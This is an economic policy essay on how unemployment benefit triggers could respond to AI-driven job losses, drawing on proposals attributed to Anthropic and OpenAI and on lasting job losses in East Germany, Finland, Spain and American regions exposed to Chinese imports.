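If AI kept two million graduates from finding a first job, unemployment would rise from 4.5 to 5.7 percent. That is high enough to trigger the lowest tier but far below the threshold for the highest. If half of the graduates gave up looking, they would no longer count as unemployed, and the rate would be 5.1 percent, too low even for the lowest tier. A rise within a year might trigger the half-point rule. If the rise to 5.7 percent took three years, unemployment would increase by only about 0.4 points a year, and the rule would never apply.

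For graduates who have never been hired, qualifying for benefits matters more than when those benefits are extended. Extra weeks of insurance would not help them even if the trigger worked, because they don't qualify for insurance at all. The bill would offer them a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week for 26 weeks, available at any unemployment rate.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main guide to how much governments should do, because it is widely understood and regularly measured. Its second level of response, at about 10 percent unemployment, or 17 million people in a labour force of 170 million, includes longer unemployment insurance and payments to people whose insurance has run out. By then, benefits under the 2025 bill would already have been at their maximum for some time. Anthropic criticises the existing trigger for responding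 late and unevenly, and wants an automatic one that is the same in every state, but it doesn't propose a threshold.

The third level begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", but it is unclear which peak this means. The highest monthly rate since the Second World War was 14.8 percent, in April 2020, while economists put the rate in 1933 at around 25 percent. The difference is about 17 million people, so a law would have to specify which peak it uses. At this level Anthropic would gradually move everyone's benefits towards a common amount, because it becomes harder to justify basing them on a salary someone last earned years ago.

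Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labour. It warns that some measures meant for a temporary shock could make a lasting fall worse, because they tie income more closely to employment. But either could produce an unemployment rate of 10 percent, so somebody would still have to decide, perhaps a year or two later, which one it was.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes measuring AI's effects directly and automatically expanding cash, training and wage insurance when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but it doesn't define them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas exploratory and invites others to improve them.

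This approach could catch a hiring freeze while overall unemployment was still low. It would also be easier than proving why a particular clerk lost her job, because statisticians can estimate an average effect without deciding any individual case. But the estimates still vary too much to write into law. The shortfall of young workers that Meng and Chen found nearly disappears in one survey when they combine the data differently. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of job cuts that employers blame on AI is also too volatile. It rose more than sixteenfold between October and November 2026, so a monthly threshold could be missed by a wide margin one month and easily passed the next.

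The problem would be greater if extra help depended on displacement in particular industries, as the Searchlight Institute reports OpenAI wants. Each industry would need its own reliable estimate, and its employers and unions would have a stake in the figure.

### Other statistics

Some ordinary statistics would work better as triggers than a single unemployment rate or an estimate of AI's effects. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job falls when people lose their jobs, even if they then stop looking for work, whereas the unemployment rate may not rise. A similar figure for people in their twenties would show a hiring freeze sooner, but it would have to exclude students, since many young people stay at university when jobs are scarce.

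The most relevant number for deciding how long unemployment insurance should last is the share of unemployed people who have been looking for work for more than six months. If it rises, more people are reaching the end of their benefits without finding work, whatever the cause. It rises late, but so does the need for more weeks of benefits. The number of people who exhaust their insurance would be a worse choice, because a state that pays benefits for only 12 weeks will have more of them than one that pays for 26.

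An uncertain indicator can still be useful if it triggers a vote rather than a payment. Congress could require itself to vote within 60 days on support for displaced workers whenever the employment gap between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations exceeded a set threshold. If the indicator was wrong, Congress would have held an unnecessary debate and vote.

### False alarms

The half-point rule has already given one false alarm. Economists call it the Sahm rule, after Claudia Sahm, who proposed it to start stimulus payments early in a recession. It was met in the summer of 2024, partly because more people had started looking for work, but no recession followed. Had the 2025 bill been in force then, every state would have added 13 weeks of benefits.

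That mistake would have been fairly cheap, because only people who had exhausted their regular insurance would have received anything. The average weekly benefit in 2024 was $454, so if a million people had each drawn all 13 weeks, the cost would have been $5.9 billion. Most of these people were out of work and could have used the money. If the same rule had sent $1,000 to each of 260 million adults, it would have cost $260 billion.

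A government can therefore use a sensitive trigger for extending unemployment insurance, but it needs a much less sensitive one for cash payments to everyone. For the expensive measures, it could also require two signs at once, such as a rise in unemployment and a fall in the employment rate, though it would then act a little later.

### Who should control the spending

The most serious objection to automatic triggers is that elected legislatures should decide how to spend public money. Bunning was right that Congress had not paid for the extension he blocked. The BDA, which represents Germany's employers, makes a similar complaint about delegated powers. It notes that the unemployment fund's reserves ran out long ago, and it asked the government to account for the extra cost of longer short-time work when approving the agency's budget. When ministers extend the scheme, the people who pay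 contributions are the first to cover the cost.

According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, some German economists object in principle to insurance paying for longer just because the economy is weak when the loss occurs. That principle would rule out both the German extensions and the American triggers. The objection isn't very convincing. Fire insurance pays more when the damage is greater, and unemployment insurance covers the time people spend without a wage, which is longer when few firms are hiring.

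A stronger objection is that crises differ. Extended Benefits require recipients to search for work in a "systematic and sustained" way, which made little sense in April 2020, when governments wanted people to stay at home. A trigger designed for AI might be equally unsuitable for the next pandemic. Legislatures will have to keep adjusting the rules, and they should probably vote separately on a new benefit, such as cash for every adult.

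Congress has extended unemployment insurance in every recession for decades. If an automatic trigger did this instead, Congress could still stop the payments. Members who thought the extra weeks too expensive would need a majority in both houses and a president willing to sign their bill. At present, the people who want to continue the payments have to win that support, usually in the last week before the money runs out.

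## What happened when large numbers of jobs disappeared for good

The programmes of 2020 supported people through a pause in work, and most then went back to the same kind of work. East Germany, Finland, Spain and the American regions that competed with Chinese factories are a better guide to lasting job losses, because many of the jobs lost there never returned.

| Place | Jobs lost | Time it took | Recovery |
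|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 3.4 million, about 35 percent | 3 years, from 1989 | Unemployment fell sharply only after 2005 |
| Finland | About 450,000, nearly a fifth | 4 years, from 1990 | Employment back to its old level around 2008 |
| Spain | 3.8 million, nearly a fifth | 6½ years, from 2007 | Employment back to its old level in 2023 |
| US regions competing with China | About 1.5 million in manufacturing | 17 years, from 1990 | Job growth after 2010, mostly for other workers |

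If AI removed a tenth of jobs in two years, the loss would be about as fast as Finland's and a third as fast as East Germany's at its worst.

### East Germany after 1990

On July 1, 1990, East Germany adopted the West German mark. This made its goods far too expensive for its old customers in Eastern Europe and exposed its firms to Western competition. Bonin and Zimmermann (2000), in *The Post-Unification German Labor Market*, cite an early estimate that only 8 percent of the workforce worked in firms that could cover their operating costs. Two years after reunification, industrial production was 73 percent below its 1989 level, according to *Economic collapse and a new beginning after 1990* (German History in Documents and Images).

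The government turned first to short-time work, often at zero hours, meaning people did no work at all. About two million East Germans were on short-time work in the spring of 1991. The European Commission's *Employment Observatory East Germany* (1995) reports that the employment agency spent 10 billion marks on it in the East that year, compared with 7.8 billion on unemployment insurance. The agency was trying to keep people formally employed until new jobs appeared, but most of the old jobs were already unviable.

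As short-time work shrank, the agency moved people into training, which had almost 500,000 participants in 1992, and into job creation schemes, which had around 400,000. *Agents of Active Labor Market Policy* (Knuth, 1996) describes nearly 400 new non-profit companies that employed people in the job creation schemes. Many of these companies took workers from the Treuhand, the federal agency that was privatising East German industry and wanted smaller workforces to attract buyers.

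A worker facing dismissal from a Treuhand firm could move to one of these companies without a day of unemployment. In return she often had to give up her old contract and her right to challenge the dismissal in court. The new company might use a public grant to employ her for a year or two, clearing industrial waste or dismantling machinery. Her severance pay often stayed in trust, and the company kept the interest until she left. About a fifth of those who left these companies did so early because they had found a regular job.

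Until the end of 1992, people who lost their jobs at 55 or over could retire early. The number receiving early retirement benefits peaked at about 893,000 in 1993, when the benefits cost the agency more than unemployment insurance in the East did. Hardly any of the recipients ever worked again.

East Germany had lost 3.9 million jobs by 1993, but an average of only 1.15 million East Germans were registered as unemployed that year. Others were in the programmes, and about a million had moved to western Germany or commuted there.

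Between 1991 and 1995 the employment agency spent about 205 billion marks in the East. East German contributions covered only 55 billion of this, while West German contributions covered 90 billion and the federal budget 60 billion. The contribution rate rose from 4.3 to 6.8 percent of wages, so western workers and employers paid for much of the spending through a tax on jobs.

### What the East German programmes achieved

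About 59 percent of people in job creation schemes later found work, but most studies that compared them with similar unemployed people found that the schemes either had no effect on their chances of getting a regular job or reduced those chances. Participants may have searched less for other work while they had a wage, and employers may have seen participation as a bad sign.

Training has a better record. Early studies disagreed, but Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch followed people for eight years in *The Curse and Blessing of Training the Unemployed in a Changing Economy* and found that most programmes improved employment and earnings in the long run. So a government that judged retraining after a year or two might well close a programme that worked.

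Time spent in a scheme also restored a person's right to unemployment insurance. People could therefore alternate between schemes and benefits for years without falling to a lower level of support, and for many, temporary insurance in effect became permanent. Bonin and Zimmermann report that more than two thirds of participants in training or job creation either had no job afterwards or entered another programme.

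Holding on to workers may also have harmed them. According to the University of Halle's *Labor Market*, people dismissed early found jobs in the new economy, while those on zero hours missed a period of unusual openness that was already ending in 1992. This is plausible, but the people who left first were probably also the easiest to employ, and they could find jobs partly because two million others weren't yet competing with them.

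In 1998 regular employment was still only 58 percent of its 1989 level. *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle* (2026) shows that unemployment peaked in 2005 and then fell towards the western rate. By then many of the workers who lost their jobs in 1991 had reached pension age. Gathmann calculates that employees who were 45 or older in 1990 lost between 23 and 30 percent of their relative earning power, because the new economy paid less for what they knew. Thirty years after unification, median disposable income in the East was 85 percent of the western level, but average household wealth was less than half, according to Bartels and Neef (2023).

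### Finland in the early 1990s

Finland had a full welfare state when its credit boom collapsed, its banks failed and its trade with the Soviet Union disappeared. Output fell by about a tenth in three years, and unemployment rose from around 3 percent in 1990 to more than 16 percent in 1994.

Finland's earnings-related insurance paid benefits five days a week for up to 500 days, or almost two years. In 1994 the government added a means-tested benefit with no time limit for people who had used up their insurance or never qualified for it. Long-term unemployment still made Finns poorer, but these benefits left most of them with some income. Reformers now recommend a similar arrangement for an AI shock.

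Public job creation did worse. A 1987 law required the authorities to offer six months of work to the long-term unemployed. The government could afford this while there were few of them, but dropped the requirement when their number rose suddenly and sharply, which was when people most needed the guarantee.

Older Finns could leave work through a route known as the unemployment tunnel. Someone who lost a job at 53 could draw unemployment insurance for almost two years, then an extended benefit until 60, and then a special pension. About half of the unemployed people eligible for this route effectively stopped looking for work. Employers used it too, because dismissing a 54-year-old seemed less cruel than dismissing a 40-year-old. In 1997 the government raised the entry age to 55, and people aged 53 and 54 became less likely to lose their jobs.

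Finland's social spending rose from 26 to 35 percent of GDP within a few years. Roughly a third of that increase came from the fall in GDP, which made the same spending a larger share of the economy. Public debt rose from about 14 percent of GDP to nearly 60, partly because of bank rescues and lost tax revenue. Finland could borrow that much because it had owed so little before the crisis. Many governments today already owe more, relative to GDP, than Finland did after it.

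Household disposable incomes remained almost as equal during the slump as before it, because benefits replaced much of what the unemployed lost. Inequality rose in the second half of the decade, when the economy was growing quickly. Capital income at the top rose sharply, and the government had trimmed benefits in many small steps. *The state of Finland's public sector and its future outlook* concludes that the country nonetheless largely preserved its basic security and kept one of the most equal income distributions in the world.

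By 1996 Finland was producing slightly more than in 1990, but almost 15 percent of its workforce was still unemployed. The firms that grew, such as electronics makers, needed different workers from those the closed firms had employed.

### Spain from 2008

Spanish unemployment was 8 percent in 2007 and a third of jobs were temporary, according to Eurofound's *Government plan to boost economy and protect unemployed people* (2009). After the housing boom ended, unemployment reached about 27 percent in early 2013, and much of the lost construction work never came back.

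Spain's unemployment insurance was fairly generous to people with long careers, who could claim it for up to two years. But a worker needed 360 days of contributions within six years to qualify, and that minimum earned only four months of benefit, as Unédic's *Spanish unemployment insurance system* (2020) explains. A temporary worker dismissed in early 2009 could therefore run out of insurance by the summer, while a colleague dismissed from a permanent job could draw it until 2011.

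A 35-year-old bricklayer with no children who earned €1,500 a month and lost a permanent job in April 2009 would have received €1,050 a month for six months and then €900 a month for eighteen. His insurance payments would have ended in April 2011. He would not have qualified for ordinary assistance, which was mainly for people with dependants or people over 45.

In August 2009 the government introduced a stopgap payment for people like him of about €420 a month for six months. At first it covered only people whose benefits ran out from that month on, but after protests the government extended it to those whose benefits had run out earlier that year. In 2011 the government replaced it with PREPARA, which Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes as a combination of cash, career guidance and retraining. The bricklayer could get €400 a month from PREPARA for six months. By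 the end of 2011 he had no unemployment benefit of any kind, and Spanish unemployment was still rising.

Few of the people who reached this point received regional minimum income benefits. *Spain's welfare system*, an overview by the consultancy Policy in Practice, reports that these benefits covered 3.1 percent of the population in the Basque Country and 0.3 percent in most other areas, although the Basque Country had less poverty and unemployment than most. The benefits were hardest to afford in the regions that needed them most.

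In 2010, nearly four fifths of registered unemployed people with work experience received a benefit. By 2015, little more than half did. Spending on unemployment benefits doubled to about €32 billion between 2007 and 2010 but later fell, largely because people had used up their entitlement. The fall in spending was therefore not a reliable sign that the crisis was easing.

Many people moved in with parents or lived on a grandparent's pension. From August 2012, PREPARA's means test counted the income of parents who lived with the applicant, so a bricklayer who had moved back home to save on rent could lose his €400 because of his father's pension.

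Spain has since filled part of the gap. Someone under 45 without dependants can now get six months of assistance after using up at least 360 days of insurance, and people with dependants can get up to 30 months, according to Barcelona City Council's *Unemployment benefit for those whose contributory benefit has come to an end*. Those over 52 can often draw assistance until they retire, while the state pays their pension contributions. The bricklayer would do better under these rules, but his six months of assistance would still have run out long before the six-year slump ended.

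### American regions and Chinese imports

The American losses came more slowly and were smaller relative to the national workforce, but most were in factory towns in the South and Midwest. In *China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

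In places where imports from China rose by an extra $1,000 per worker over a decade, the share of working-age adults with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. A quarter of that fall came from people becoming unemployed, and the rest from people leaving the labour force. About one in ten of those who lost work ended up on federal disability insurance, which pays people whose health prevents them from working.

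The same $1,000 of imports raised government transfers by $58 a year for each resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress created for these workers, accounted for 23 cents of that. Disability insurance accounted for $8.40, about 36 times as much. Unemployment insurance added $3.42, retirement benefits $10 and medical benefits about $18. Some of these estimates are imprecise.

These transfers replaced only a small part of the lost income. Wage income fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while income from Social Security and welfare rose by only $17 in household surveys.

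In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed the workers themselves until 2019. After 2010 the affected places gained more jobs than they had lost, mostly in services such as schools, health care, shops and restaurants. But most of these jobs went to young adults and immigrants who had never worked in the factories. By 2019 the former factory workers had mostly caught up in employment, but they were still less likely to work in well-paid industries. They had also become less likely to take a job in another region, contrary to what economists had expected.

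The researchers suggest that pensions and public health insurance may have paid for part of the local recovery. For example, retired furniture makers need nurses, and the federal government pays much of the nurses' wages.

### When insurance ends

In all these places, unemployment insurance supported people for the first year or two. After that, those still out of work could claim benefits only on the grounds of old age, ill health or poverty. People who didn't qualify on any of these grounds relied on relatives.

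Few people return to work after taking early retirement or going on disability insurance. Americans on disability insurance who take a steady job may eventually lose both the payment and the health coverage that comes with it, which is a large risk for a 55-year-old whose factory has closed.

That makes the outlets expensive even when the monthly payment is modest. A year of insurance costs 12 payments, but supporting somebody from 55 to 65 costs 120. A government that refuses to extend insurance for a second year to save money may end up paying for ten years of support. That support can be worth the money for a miner of 60 in a town without jobs, who may gain little from two years of retraining, but it makes much less sense for an office administrator of 50.

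Early retirement can also hurt the young. In *The Transformation of the East*, Ketzmerick (2016) argues that early retirement and the other emergency measures distorted the age structure of East German companies and made it harder for the next generation to find work. Because the oldest staff had all left at around the same time, few jobs opened up through retirement for years afterwards.

The people who have lost most to AI so far are in their early twenties. Graduates that age are too young for early retirement, which absorbed nearly a million East Germans, and they can't claim disability benefits if they are healthy. A larger share of the burden would therefore fall on their parents.

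### Incomes and social peace

Defenders of these arrangements reply that they kept people out of poverty and prevented unrest. They have a good case on income in Germany and Finland. Real household incomes in East Germany rose in the first years after unification, despite the collapse in employment, and pensioners gained the most. Households with someone in a training or job creation scheme had about three quarters of the income of households living on wages. Income inequality rose, and Biewen (2001), in *Unemployment, Retirement, Female Labor Market Participation and Income Inequality*, attributes a considerable part of the increase to changes in who worked. Inequality would have risen much more without the transfers. The defence fails in the American regions, where support was limited.

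It is less clear that the benefits kept social peace. In March 1991, when about two million East Germans were on short-time work, 60,000 people protested. In 1993 potash miners in Thuringia occupied their mine and went on hunger strike for 81 days to stop its closure. There was no general revolt, however, and the benefits plausibly helped prevent one.

Kellermann (2022), in *Trust we lost*, used a long-running household survey to compare East Germans who were laid off in the Treuhand years with those who kept their jobs. Up to 30 years later, those laid off trusted other people less, were less interested in politics and were more likely to support a radical party or none. Kellermann found no similar effect among West Germans who lost jobs in the same years, or among East Germans who lost them later.

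She concludes that people blamed the state because a state agency had managed the layoffs. Her study shows that money alone failed to repair the damage, but it can't show that the support was useless, because it doesn't compare people who received generous support with people who didn't. After an AI shock, people might blame private companies at first, but they might blame the state if an official rejected their claim for help.

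### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American job losses were concentrated in certain places, and the East German ones in a region next to a much richer one. An East German machinist could commute to a job in Hanover, but commuting wouldn't help a payroll clerk replaced by software that every employer can buy. When a furniture factory closes, the town's restaurants lose customers too. But clerical job losses would be spread over many cities where most people still had work, so fewer places would collapse, except for towns that depend on call centres.

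East Germany's 16 million people also had the support of about 60 million West Germans, and in 1995 net public transfers from the west equalled 40 percent of East German GDP. If AI displaced workers throughout Germany, no unaffected region could fund such transfers. Finland is the better comparison for a country without outside support, and it needed a fourfold rise in its debt ratio.

The most hopeful difference from East Germany and Finland is that AI should make the economy larger. East German output fell by about a third in two years, and Finland had less to share just as more people needed help. But the United States grew richer overall while Chinese imports closed its factories, and its adjustment programme still paid out only those 23 cents.

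### Early signs of a lasting loss

The German and Spanish governments both began with measures for a temporary problem. The mistake was understandable, because unemployment figures look much the same in the first months of a slump as they do at the start of a permanent loss of jobs.

The most informative evidence would be how people leave unemployment insurance. An agency could follow everyone who began a claim in a given month and check six months later whether they had returned to their old employer, found the same kind of job elsewhere, changed occupation or found no work. After an ordinary recession, many people return to similar work as hiring picks up. If payroll clerks were not returning to payroll work even though other occupations were hiring again, the loss would probably be structural. The results would come early enough to act on, since most American states stop paying benefits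 after about six months.

Comparing output with employment could be another way to tell whether lost jobs will return. In Finland, output had recovered by 1996 and employment hadn't, but it took six years for the national figures to show this clearly. The same comparison within an industry could work much sooner. If accounting firms were handling more clients than before the layoffs with a fifth fewer staff, there would be little reason to expect those jobs to come back.

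A drop in hiring may be the earliest warning that jobs are disappearing for good. American factories exposed to Chinese competition shrank in the long run mainly because fewer young men started work in them, and much less because older workers left. Hiring of young people also falls in every recession, so the useful sign is that it stays low in occupations exposed to AI after recovering elsewhere.

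A rise in applications for disability benefits or early pensions from laid-off office workers would be a later, worrying sign, because it would mean that people had begun to give up on finding work. A government that wanted any of these figures would have to prepare now. The wage records that most American states keep for unemployment insurance list a worker's employer and earnings but not occupation, so they couldn't show whether a payroll clerk had found another payroll job.
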